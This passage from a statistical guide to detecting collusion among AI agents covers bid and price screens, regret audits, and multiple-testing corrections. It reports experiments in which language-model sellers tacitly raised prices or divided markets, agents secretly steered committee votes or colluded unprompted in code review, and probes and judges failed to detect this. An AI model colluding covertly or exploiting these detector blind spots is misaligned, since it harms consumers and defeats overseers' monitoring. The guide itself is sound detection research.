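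Agents can also respond to meaningless similarity scores. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more at higher scores even when the scores supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored such scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. If a platform displays similarity scores, an analyst should therefore record both the score each pair saw and how similar the agents actually were. Randomising the displayed score would show how much of the cooperation it caused.

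## Tests for collusion in prices, bids and results

Colluding agents may never deal with each other, so the analyst also has to examine what they charged, bid or won. Economists have long compared prices, bids and results with those expected under competition, because cartels seldom leave a record of their meetings. Most of their tests need some adjustment for agents that share a model.

### Bids that costs do not explain

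Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye proposed two tests in 2003 and applied them to bids for road-repair contracts in the American Midwest. Both start with a regression that predicts each bid from the bidders' costs and public information about the job. The conditional independence test checks whether the parts of different firms' bids that the regression leaves unexplained are unrelated. The exchangeability test checks whether all firms respond to costs in the same way, so that two firms that swapped costs would also swap bids.

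Suppose agents A01 and A02 bid on five jobs, and a regression fitted to many agents' bids gives these predictions:

| Job | A01 predicted | A01 actual | A02 predicted | A02 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | $64 | $66 | $69 |
| 2 | $72 | $70 | $60 | $57 |
| 3 | $54 | $55 | $72 | $74 |
| 4 | $84 | $80 | $78 | $75 |
| 5 | $66 | $67 | $54 | $55 |

The residuals (actual minus predicted bids) are 4, −2, 1, −4 and 1 for A01, and 3, −3, 2, −3 and 1 for A02. The products of the two agents' residuals on each job sum to 33, and the squared residuals sum to 38 for A01 and 32 for A02. The correlation is therefore 33/√(38 × 32) ≈ 0.95. If the residuals were independent and normally distributed, a correlation this far from zero would occur in about 1.5% of sets of five jobs.

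An agreement between the agents could explain this, but so could their use of the same model. For example, the description of job 1 might mention an urgent deadline, and every copy of the model might add a few dollars for urgency. The operator could check by asking isolated copies of the model to bid on the same jobs. If their residuals averaged 3, −2, 2, −4 and 1, subtracting these averages from the agents' residuals would leave 1, 0, −1, 0 and 0 for A01 and 0, −1, 0, 1 and 0 for A02, and the correlation would be zero.

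Real models can match even more closely. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated markets with four sellers, each running on one of four inexpensive language models. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50, before any of them had seen a rival's price.

Two competing agents could fail the exchangeability test if they run on different models, because different models may respond differently to the same situation. In the first 30 periods of Lee's markets, Gemini sellers closed about 41% of the price gap with their cheapest rival in the next period, compared with 7% for GPT sellers. Competing agents that run on the same model could instead fail the independence test.

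A careful ring can also pass both tests. If each member works out its competitive bid and adds 20%, the bids still follow costs in the same way and need not have correlated residuals.

### Comparing suspects with outsiders

An investigator who already suspects certain bidders can compare their bids with everyone else's. Robert Porter and Douglas Zona did this in 1993 with bids for highway contracts on Long Island. Among firms outside the alleged ring, costs helped explain both who won and how the losing bids ranked. The ring members' losing bids did not follow costs in the same way, which suggests they were phantom bids, meant only to make the auction look competitive.

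In an agent log, the analyst could regress losing bids on costs separately for suspects and outsiders. If a $10 rise in cost raises outsiders' losing bids by $9 but suspects' by only $1, the suspects were probably not trying to win those jobs. Like placebo pairs, the outsiders should run on the same models as the suspects and have similar instructions.

It is also better to choose outsiders from other markets, because sellers outside a ring can benefit from its high prices. Lee measures collusion on a scale from competitive profits (0%) to monopoly profits (100%). DeepSeek sellers reached 24% when they competed only with one another, but 87% in markets with two Gemini sellers. The Gemini sellers in those markets reached 59%, so an analyst using the DeepSeek sellers as a competitive benchmark would conclude that the Gemini sellers were competing unusually hard.

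### Unusually steady prices

Cartels may keep prices steady when costs change, because members could mistake a price change for cheating. A variance screen flags markets where prices vary little relative to their average. In 2006, Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues described a scheme to rig bids for frozen perch. When it collapsed, the average price fell by 16%, while the standard deviation more than tripled.

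How steady prices are is a poor guide to how high they are in Lee's markets, so a variance screen would flag some harmless markets and miss the most expensive ones. Prices settled in 14 of the 20 runs with four DeepSeek sellers, but profits were near the competitive level in ten of the 20, so at least four runs had steady prices and little or no extra profit. With four GPT sellers, prices did not settle in any run, yet they averaged 2.62, well above both the competitive price of 1.33 and the monopoly price of 2.05.

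Even a good screen usually only starts an investigation. According to Chassang and Ortner, plaintiffs in American collusion cases have often used suspicious price patterns to persuade a court to hear the case and give them access to private documents. One such case, against Nasdaq market-makers, built on academic research. In 2007 the Supreme Court made this harder by ruling that parallel conduct was not enough to open a case without evidence of a plausible agreement. For AI agents, the private documents could include messages and instructions, which may settle questions that can't be settled from prices.

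### Profitable bids that nobody made

In 2022, Sylvain Chassang, Kei Kawai, Jun Nakabayashi and Juan Ortner published a set of screens that check whether bidders passed up easy profits. Suppose an agent bids $100 on each of 100 jobs and wins 40, and in 39 of those wins the next-lowest bid is above $105. If it had bid $105 every time, it would have won 39 jobs and been paid $4,095 instead of $4,000. It would also have had one less job to do, so its profit would have been higher whatever its costs were.

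A well-informed competitive agent would have noticed the gap between its winning bids and the next lowest, and raised its bids. A bidding ring is one possible explanation for why none did. The other members may bid well above the chosen winner to make sure it wins, and the winner may keep to the agreed price. Checking whether an agent should have bid less is harder, because that depends on its costs.

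Language models could also produce these gaps by favouring round numbers. If every agent bids in multiples of $10, no bid will fall between $100 and $110, even without collusion. The analyst can check whether the same gaps appear when isolated copies of the agents bid, and whether the gaps are wider when a suspected partner is also bidding.

### Favours repaid at the next meeting

Some logs record wins and losses instead of prices. Mark Duggan and Steven Levitt developed a test for such data in a 2002 study of professional sumo. Each wrestler has 15 bouts in a tournament, and the eighth win is worth far more than the others because it largely determines whether he rises or falls in the rankings.

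Wrestlers who needed one more win near the end of a tournament won much more often than their records predicted. The next time the same two wrestlers met, the earlier winner did unusually badly, as if he were returning a favour, which extra effort in the first match would not explain. Surprising wins were also more common between wrestlers who had met often, and disappeared when the media were paying close attention to match-rigging.

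An analyst can apply the same design to agents that meet repeatedly:

1. Find a rule that makes a result much more valuable to one agent than to the other, such as a bonus for an eighth win in a week.
2. Predict the result from both agents' contests with others.
3. Compare the prediction with what happened when only one of the two was close to the bonus.
4. Compare them again at the pair's next meeting, when neither has anything special at stake.

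Suppose the log contains 200 evenly matched pairs, and the agent that needs the bonus wins 70% of the time but only 42% of the pairs' next meetings. Extra effort or luck could explain the 70%, but the agent's win rate should then return to about 50%. If the meetings are independent, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so 42% is about 2.3 standard errors below 50%.

There may still be an innocent explanation, since an agent that used most of its computing budget to win the bonus might be weaker for a while. It should then do worse against everyone, whereas an agent repaying a favour should do worse only against the partner that helped it.

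Alternating favours are better evidence of coordination than the joint acceptances in Cahyono's code-checking experiment, which could occur if each agent accepted out of habit, independently of the other. To take turns, each agent has to treat the same partner differently depending on who needs the win. That requires a memory of earlier meetings or some other record, so the analyst should check what each agent could look up. If the log shows no returned favour, the agents may still have colluded and returned the favour somewhere outside the log.

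### Audits based on regret

Regret is the extra profit that a seller could have made by pricing differently. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed requiring sellers to show that their regret is low. They use a strict version called calibrated regret:

R = max over σ of the average of [profitₜ(σ(pₜ)) − profitₜ(pₜ)]

Here pₜ is the seller's price in round t, and σ is any rule that replaces each price with another, such as changing every $10 price to $9. A simpler measure, best-in-hindsight regret, allows only rules that replace every price with the same fixed price.

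The difference matters if a seller knows something about demand. Take a seller with a cost of $4 per unit that charges $10 on busy days and $8 on quiet days, with equal numbers of each. Its daily profits at each price would be:

| Price | Busy day | Quiet day | Average if charged every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | $42 | $30 | $36 |
| $8 | $56 | $20 | $38 |
| $9 | $70 | $0 | $35 |
| $10 | $60 | $0 | $30 |

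The seller earns an average of $40 a day, more than any fixed price would bring, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it charges a dollar too much on both kinds of day. If it charged $9 whenever it now charges $10, and $7 whenever it now charges $8, its average profit would rise to $50 a day, so its calibrated regret is $10 a day. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that best-in-hindsight regret, the weaker measure, can fail even when sellers have no special information. In the paper's example, one seller manipulates another's learning algorithm so that prices are often above the competitive level, yet neither seller has significant best-in-hindsight regret in the long run.

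#### What the auditor needs

For each round, the auditor needs the price the seller posted, the quantity it sold and the probability that its algorithm would choose each possible price. The auditor uses these probabilities to estimate what other prices would have earned. If an algorithm charges $9 in a random tenth of rounds, the auditor can use sales in those rounds to estimate what it would have sold at $9 in the rest. Unlike the 2022 bid screens, the audit doesn't require rivals' bids or a detailed model of demand.

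The original audit required every possible price to have some chance of being chosen. The 2025 version drops this requirement. It assumes that a higher price never sells more units than a lower one, and that the seller would have sold as many units at untried prices as this allows. If the seller in the example sells 14 units at $8 on busy days and never tries $9, the auditor assumes it could also have sold 14 at $9. A seller can pass only if its regret is low even under these assumptions.

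A language-model agent usually reports one price and no probabilities. An operator who has saved the agent's exact input could estimate the probabilities by submitting it many times and counting how often each price comes up. Hartline and colleagues suggest approximating them by pooling prices from a short period, provided that the algorithm changes slowly. Their method may still need a very large number of rounds, so it suits busy online markets better than a log of a few hundred deals.

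#### What a pass proves

A pass means that the seller's prices in this log were close to the most profitable response to the market, for at least one cost that the auditor considers plausible. It doesn't show that the algorithm won't collude in other runs, because an algorithm that tossed a coin to decide whether to collude would pass whenever it didn't collude.

A colluding seller can pass the test if the auditor accepts too wide a range of costs. In the example, if the cost were $6.50 instead of $4, charging $10 on busy days and $8 on quiet days would be as profitable as any alternative, so an auditor who accepts costs of up to $6.50 would pass the seller. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error how much profit each price brings in each situation. The colluding sellers had high regret when the auditor knew their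 costs well, but low regret when the auditor allowed costs far above the true ones.

One seller passing the test doesn't rule out collusion in the market. A seller with low calibrated regret may be responding sensibly to a rival that manipulates it into charging high prices. In that case the rival should fail the test, so the auditor needs to test both sellers.

A seller can fail the test without colluding, because pricing badly also produces high regret. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable for a legal rule, since profit-seeking sellers can easily obtain algorithms that optimise. It is a bigger problem for an analyst who wants to know whether two language-model agents coordinated.

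### Pricing experiments with AI agents

Modern research on algorithmic collusion builds heavily on a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which two Q-learning algorithms repeatedly set prices for competing products. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Because such algorithms needed long and costly training, some economists doubted that firms would use them.

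Language models don't need this training. In Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 periods. They saw each other's past prices but could not send messages and were not told how demand worked. Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with an instruction not to undermine profitability, and 21 with an instruction mentioning that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level in both cases, but the profitability instruction led to higher prices and brought total profits close to the monopoly level. Later tests with GPT-5.2 also produced high prices.

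Some of the agents' plans mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the markets to early periods and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. Each replacement also erased the agent's notes on what it had learned, but that alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war, so an analyst who searched a log for the phrase could easily underestimate how much the idea affected prices.

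#### Agents that differ

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether high prices survive when sellers differ. Their main agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents had instructions to value future profits almost as much as current ones, while short-sighted agents cared only about the current period. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods, and a run ended early if prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods. A smaller check used GPT-5 mini, with five runs per condition. The table shows how far average prices were above the competitive price of $1.47:

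| Two sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% | 57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% | 36% |
| Both patient, but one cannot see its rival's prices | 7% | 42% |
| Both short-sighted | 0% | −29% |

Differences in patience and data lowered prices for both models, though GPT-5 mini's remained high. A difference in size had little effect, since a 32-billion-parameter agent and a 14-billion-parameter agent still charged 21% more than the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues found that an instruction to avoid collusion brought GPT-5 mini's prices close to cost in most conditions.

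They conclude that adding sellers makes collusion harder, reporting that prices were 11% too high with four patient sellers and 3% with five. But these percentages use the competitive price for a market with two sellers. By Lee's calculation for the same demand formula, the competitive price with four sellers is $1.33, so their average price of $1.63 was about 23% too high, practically the same excess as with two. The same formula gives about $1.31 for five sellers, which would put their reported price of $1.51 about 15% too high. Coordination did become harder, since five sellers also failed to settle on a common price within 1,000 periods, but overcharging fell much less than the reported percentages suggest.

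Lee's experiment covered 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. Markets of four Claude sellers reached 79% of the way to monopoly profits, and markets of four Gemini sellers reached 72%. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 92%, while markets with one seller from each of the four models averaged only 2%. Gemini sellers charged slightly more than the Claude or DeepSeek sellers they shared markets with, and tended to earn less. An investigator who looks only for the most profitable seller may therefore miss the one that keeps prices high.

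Agents may also divide a market instead of raising prices together. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which language-model firms did this without exchanging messages. As Lee describes it, each firm withdrew from whichever of the two products its rival could make more cheaply. Specialising this way can be efficient, so the analyst would also have to check whether output fell and prices rose.

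#### Messages in an auction

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which five buyers and five sellers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. The sellers could message one another in ten sessions but not in another ten. When they could, they asked for higher prices, and a language model that rated their reasoning found more signs of coordination.

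The evidence that messages made collusion profitable is weaker. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the 95% intervals overlapped ($88.06 to $92.87 and $86.18 to $89.69). The sellers' total profit was lower with messages ($451) than without ($613), though these intervals also overlapped. Each agent could trade only one lot per round, so supply would equal demand at any price between $80 and $100. A price just above $90, which the paper treats as the competitive price, is therefore not in itself a sign of collusion.

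### Punishment after a forced price cut

The threat of punishment can keep prices high only if sellers value future profits enough. In Lee's market of four sellers, each seller earns 0.20 per period at the monopoly price and 0.08 at the competitive price. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at the monopoly price earns 0.34.

If the others respond by competing forever, the cut is unprofitable for a seller that values next period's profit at more than

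(0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08) = 0.54

times this period's. The model in Keppo and colleagues' paper also allows for imperfect information. If rivals notice a cut only half the time, the threshold rises to 0.70, so fewer sellers would be patient enough to keep colluding.

If the threat of punishment keeps colluding agents from cheating, an ordinary log may contain no punishments. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one of their algorithms to cut its price and observed how the other responded. The rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

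An operator could run the same test on language-model agents by saving a market, continuing it many times and, in half of the continuations, forcing one seller to cut its price. Suppose the seller normally earns 0.20 per period. It gains an extra 0.14 in the period of the cut, then earns 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16 before its profit returns to normal. It loses 0.24 over those three periods, more than it gained, so the punishment made cheating unprofitable. If nobody reacts to the cut, the seller could have earned more by cutting its price all along, and fear of an actual punishment cannot explain why it didn't.

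A seller may lower its price after a rival's cut to punish the rival or simply to compete. Fish and colleagues found that a one-dollar cut by a rival predicted a cut of about ten cents in the next period under the instruction about profitability, and two cents under the other instruction. They consider this consistent with rewards and punishments, but ordinary competition could produce a similar pattern. A cut larger than the most profitable one for that period, followed by a return to the old price, would be stronger evidence of punishment.

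#### Strategy or failed learning?

Some economists doubt that high prices in these experiments reflect a strategy. Lee summarises studies of simpler algorithms in which prices were high because the algorithms had tried too few alternatives, or because of how they updated their estimates. Whether an algorithm learns what other prices would have earned can determine whether prices are high or competitive. An algorithm that has never discovered that undercutting is profitable may keep its price high without expecting rivals to punish a cut.

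The evidence that language models collude is mixed. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek agents could find profitable prices when they had no rival, and charged the competitive price when told to care only about the current period. A general inability to optimise is therefore unlikely to explain why they charged more when patient. The evidence from GPT-5 mini is less convincing. Its patient agents charged $2.31, although a monopolist would have made more at about $1.92, and its short-sighted agents charged $1.05, barely above their cost of $1.

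In Lee's markets, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to about half of new undercuts with a price cut in the first 30 periods, but to only about a fifth later. DeepSeek sellers could price slightly below Gemini and keep the extra profit, so punishment did not stop this kind of cheating. These undercuts were small and the sellers chose them, so a larger, forced cut might have provoked a stronger response.

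Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at the opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half what it would have earned under competition. The agents described this as stable cooperation that nobody had a reason to leave, although any of them could have earned more by cutting its price. A regret audit would correctly show that these sellers were charging too much, but their low profits suggest that they failed to learn rather than colluded successfully.

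## How often a flagged pair is really colluding

A test flags a pair of agents whose conduct would be unusual under the null model. The chance that they actually colluded also depends on how common collusion is among the pairs tested. Suppose four of the 40 agents in the made-up log form a ring, which makes 6 of the 780 pairs colluders. A test that flags 90% of colluding pairs and 5% of innocent ones would give these results on average:

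| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding pairs | 5.4 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Innocent pairs | 38.7 | 735.3 | 774 |

Only about 12% of the 44 flagged pairs are colluding, so a flagged pair has an 88% chance of being innocent. The 5% false-alarm rate is the chance that an innocent pair gets flagged, and reading it as the chance that a flagged pair is innocent is known as the base-rate fallacy.

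Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms limit software that watches computers for break-ins more than missed attacks do. The same is true of the test on the made-up log. Catching all six colluding pairs would raise the share of correct flags only to 13%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.7% would raise that share to half, and cutting the rate to 0.08% would raise it to about 90%.

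A high detection rate can be worthless if the judge flags everything. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 marked every run as collusion when told to look for suspicious behaviour in records of agents playing blackjack. Such a judge would catch all the colluders in the made-up log, but fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

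Retesting the flagged pairs can help. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would leave about five colluding pairs and two innocent ones, so 72% of the remaining flags would be right. But if the two agents in an innocent pair behaved alike because they run on the same model, another test that looks for similar behavior would probably flag them again. A different kind of evidence would be a better follow-up, such as a distinctive item that passed from one agent to the other.

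### Testing hundreds of pairs

Even if nobody colludes, testing all 780 pairs at the 5% level produces 39 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.000064. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%.

A permutation test needs many shuffles to reach this threshold. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the p-value as

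(b + 1) / (w + 1)

where w is the number of shuffles and b is how many of them are at least as extreme as the real log. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(w + 1), so the analyst needs at least 15,599 shuffles. Murtuza's 2,000 shuffles were enough for a single test, but are only about an eighth of what 780 tests require. Even with 15,599 shuffles, a pair fails if one shuffle matches the real log. With 100,000, up to five can match.

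Some software instead reports b/w, which can be exactly zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns against using such values in corrections for multiple tests. With 99 shuffles, an innocent pair has a 1% chance of looking more extreme than all of them, so about eight of the 780 pairs would get a p-value of zero and pass any correction.

More shuffles don't help if a pair has too little data. If an agent's five sessions could have fallen in any five of eight hours, there are only 56 ways to arrange them, so the p-value can't go below about 0.018.

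An analyst who can score all pairs on the same scale can avoid most of this work. They shuffle the whole log a thousand times and record the highest score of any pair in each shuffle. They then flag only the pairs whose score in the real log is above 95% of these maximums. This threshold also accounts for pairs that share an agent, because those pairs appear together in every shuffle.

#### Accepting some false alarms

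Bonferroni can miss many colluding pairs because it tries to prevent even one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are wrong. To keep this rate at 10%, the analyst ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the one at rank k with 0.10 × k/780. They find the last p-value at or below its threshold, and flag that pair and all those ranked before it. Suppose the six colluding pairs have the lowest p-values:

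| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | False-discovery threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.000064 | 0.00013 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 0.000064 | 0.00026 |
| 3 | 0.00010 | 0.000064 | 0.00038 |
| 4 | 0.00030 | 0.000064 | 0.00051 |
| 5 | 0.00050 | 0.000064 | 0.00064 |
| 6 | 0.00070 | 0.000064 | 0.00077 |
| 7 (innocent) | 0.00130 | 0.000064 | 0.00090 |

Bonferroni flags two of the six colluding pairs, while the false-discovery procedure flags all six. The false-discovery procedure's usual guarantee covers only independent tests and some forms of positive dependence, and tests on pairs that share an agent may not meet either condition. A version that is valid under any dependence divides the thresholds by about 7.2 and would flag none of the six.

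Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense when a flag only leads someone to read the agents' messages. If a flag could get an operator banned, Bonferroni is safer. Neither method can fix a bad null model. If the null model ignores that copies of a model behave alike, innocent pairs will have tiny p-values and both methods will flag them.

#### Testing groups before pairs

Testing groups of agents before pairs reduces the number of tests. Suppose eight operators each run five of the 40 agents, and the analyst tests whether each operator's agents coordinate. Eight tests give a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00625, which a test can reach with only 159 shuffles. If one operator runs all four ring members and the test flags that group, 6 of its 10 pairs are colluding. Applying the original test to those 10 pairs, with its 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, would give about 5.4 correct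 flags and 0.2 false ones.

The analyst should test the group's pairs on a different part of the log, because they may have looked unusual in the first part by luck. The groups also have to suit the suspected conduct. If the four ring members belonged to four different operators, these tests would miss the ring.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, use a method that doesn't require the analyst to choose groups in advance. It gives each agent a suspicion score and looks for the group C with the highest value of

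S(C) = (average score in C − average score of the rest) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|)

For any group size, the best group consists of the highest-scoring agents, so with 40 agents the program needs to check only 39 groups instead of about 1.1 trillion. This shortcut doesn't work if the agents look normal individually and suspicious only in combination. The analyst compares the highest S(C) with the highest values in honest logs to account for having searched many groups.

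### Planted colluders

Real logs rarely record who colluded, so analysts often measure error rates by planting colluders in a log that presumably has none. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, using data on academic conferences where reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. Members of a collusion ring bid for one another's papers in order to review them favorably. The study used one dataset of real bids from 596 reviewers at a 2021 AI conference and another of synthetic bids from 2,483 reviewers.

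The researchers first counted how many honest groups already bid heavily on one another's papers, since a detector might mistake these groups for collusion rings. They then chose authors at random to act as colluders and added bids among them, varying the size of the ring and how many of its members bid on each other. They ran several detection algorithms 50 times at each setting.

When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, no algorithm's output overlapped with the ring by more than 31% on average. The overlap is the number of people in both the output and the ring, divided by the number in either. An algorithm that named five of the ten colluders and six innocent reviewers would score 31%.

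In the real bids, no honest group of ten was as tightly connected as the planted ring. The algorithms still missed the ring, probably because they weren't given its size and had to compare it with larger, looser groups. Undetected colluders could get assigned to review up to 30% of the papers written by other ring members.

Jecmen and colleagues assumed that the original bids were honest because reviewers at the AI conference could withhold their data, and they expected colluders to do so. If some colluders remained in the data, an algorithm that correctly flagged them would appear to have raised a false alarm. This would be a serious problem on the wiki, where so many agents were in contact.

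### Computing power in advance

An analyst can use planted colluders to compute a test's power before collecting any data:

1. Simulate logs with the expected number of agents, schedules and levels of activity, but no collusion.
2. Run the whole analysis on them, from raw rows to flags, and record how often it flags innocent pairs. This step would have exposed the circular candidate pool in Murtuza's first test.
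3. Plant a ring with the smallest effect worth detecting, and record how often the analysis flags its pairs. This share is the power.
4. Repeat with different ring sizes, effects and amounts of data.

If the true power is 80%, an estimate from 50 simulated logs has a standard error of about six percentage points. With 1,000 logs, the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

In simple cases, the binomial formula is enough. Suppose each pair negotiates several times, innocent pairs make a deal 20% of the time and colluding pairs 60% of the time. If the negotiations are independent and the analyst uses the Bonferroni threshold for 780 pairs, the power is:

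| Negotiations per pair | Deals needed for a flag | Chance of flagging a colluding pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5% |
| 20 | 13 | 42% |
| 30 | 16 | 82% |

The original made-up log has only one yes-or-no outcome per pair. Innocent pairs make a deal at least 20% of the time, so a single deal is never unusual enough to flag a pair as colluding. The log can still be used to test for matching between families.

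### Choosing the innocent cases

A test's false-alarm rate depends on the innocent cases, or negatives, that the analyst tries it on. Research on probes shows that an easy set of negatives can be very misleading. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Rose and colleagues created NARCBench, a benchmark for such detectors. In its main task, a committee of four agents votes, and in half of the runs some of them have instructions to steer the vote secretly.

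The researchers measure performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes reached 1.00 on the main task, but AUROC can hide poor performance at a strict threshold. On a different set of tasks, the best method for one model caught only 38% of colluding runs when the researchers allowed false alarms on 1% of honest runs. A pair test with these rates would give about two correct flags and eight false ones in the made-up log.

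#### Agents that received the brief and declined

In NARCBench, all the colluders had instructions to collude and none of the honest agents did, so a probe could score perfectly just by recognising the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman checked this by adding agents that received the same instructions and refused. In their main task, three to eight agents running on Qwen3-14B discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. The runs differed in what some of the agents received:

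| Type of run | What the selected agents received | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders | A secret brief to steer the vote and a private channel | 1,000 |
| Decliners | The same brief and channel, with a note that they had decided not to take part | 300 |
| Honest coordinators | A brief with an honest motive and a private channel | 600 |
| Open advocates | A preference that they could disclose | 150 |
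| Cost pressure | Nothing private, but the chair publicly favoured the colluders' option | 150 |
| Controls | Nothing | 700 |
| Free choosers | The colluders' brief and channel, with a note that the decision was theirs | 900 |

A probe trained by the NARCBench method did not distinguish colluders from decliners (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, AcMAS. It flagged 88% of colluders and only 19% of control agents, but it also flagged 85% of decliners and 76% of honest coordinators.

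Training a probe with decliners among the negatives raised its AUROC against them to 1.00, but the probe could also identify decliners by their note. When the researchers removed the brief and the private messages and rescored the same public messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell to between 0.75 and 0.80 on a code-review task and with two larger models. Some of the drop may have occurred because the shortened inputs were unlike the probe's training inputs.

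The free choosers allow a fairer comparison because they all had the same prompt. Of these, 1,802 joined and 560 refused by the researchers' broader criterion. A probe trained on the clearest cases separated the two groups in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. It also separated colluders from decliners with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the brief. The activations therefore contain some information about the decision itself. But the best version of this probe caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

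The decliners are also an imperfect comparison group. They refused in 681 of their 706 private replies, yet an automatic check marked 23.8% of the decliner runs as siding with the colluders' option, and nobody checked those runs by hand.

An analyst testing pairs faces the same problem. Suppose nine agents in the made-up log received an invitation to fix prices, and four accepted. A test that in effect detects the invitation would flag all 36 pairs among the nine, but only 6 of those flags (17%) would be right. The test would still look perfect if the only negatives were pairs that had never seen the invitation, so the negatives should include agents that read it and went on competing.

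#### Timing, simple features and sample size

Mohsin and Rahman scored the runs before the vote. They counted collusion as successful only if every colluder voted for the colluders' option, so after the vote, a rule that only checked for votes for that option had an AUROC of 0.990. The equivalent mistake with a pricing log would be to define colluders by their high prices and then test a detector that uses those prices.

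A classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size separated colluders from controls with an AUROC of 0.883, but from decliners with only 0.542. If such a simple classifier does nearly as well as a complicated detector, the negatives are probably too easy.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many innocent cases. With the main set of 1,900 honest runs, a 1% rate means 19 false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman expanded the set to 3,894 runs to measure a rate of 0.1%, which means only about four false alarms. Showing with 95% confidence that a pair test's false-alarm rate is below 0.7% would take about 430 independent innocent pairs with no false alarms, or more if the pairs share agents.

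The false-alarm rate can also change in a new setting. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between the committee and code-review tasks, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. At a detection rate of 90%, an increase from 1% to 4% would reduce the share of flags that are correct in the made-up log from 41% to 15%.

#### Collusion without instructions

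Detectors that work on planted colluders may fail on agents that start colluding without instructions. Rose and colleagues tested their five methods on Shi, Zhang and Yang's code-checking task, in which nobody told the agents to collude. Three did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe also performed at chance on runs of this kind, but a simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly in their channel. An analyst should therefore check whether reading the messages works better before relying on a more complicated detector.

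### When a test finds nothing

A test that flags nobody may have had too little data. If each pair negotiated ten times, the test would miss every pair in a ring of six colluding pairs about 75% of the time. With 20 negotiations per pair, this would happen about 4% of the time, and with 30 almost never. These figures hold if the pairs are independent.

The evidence may also lie outside the log. In 57% of Mohsin and Rahman's collusion attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote. Their best detector based on every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. A better test of the same public messages would probably not catch many more. Incomplete or falsified logs cause similar problems.

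A statistic can also be too coarse, like the co-editing share on the wiki. Murtuza notes that some documented behaviour there, including an attempt to impersonate the moderator, left no obvious trace in the fields he used. A null result is more informative if the analyst states which channels and kinds of conduct the test covered and the smallest effect it would probably have detected.

### What to report

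A report on collusion or matching in a log should include:

- the opportunity set, with the number of pairs the analyst excluded and the reasons
- the null model, what it holds fixed, the number of shuffles, and every test the analyst ran, including those that found nothing
- the effect size with a confidence interval, and the power to detect the smallest effect that matters
- the direction of any departure from chance
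- the number of agents, model families and operators, as well as the number of pairs
- the result for placebo pairs and, where possible, for agents that received the same brief and declined
- the code for the whole analysis, including the tests with planted colluders
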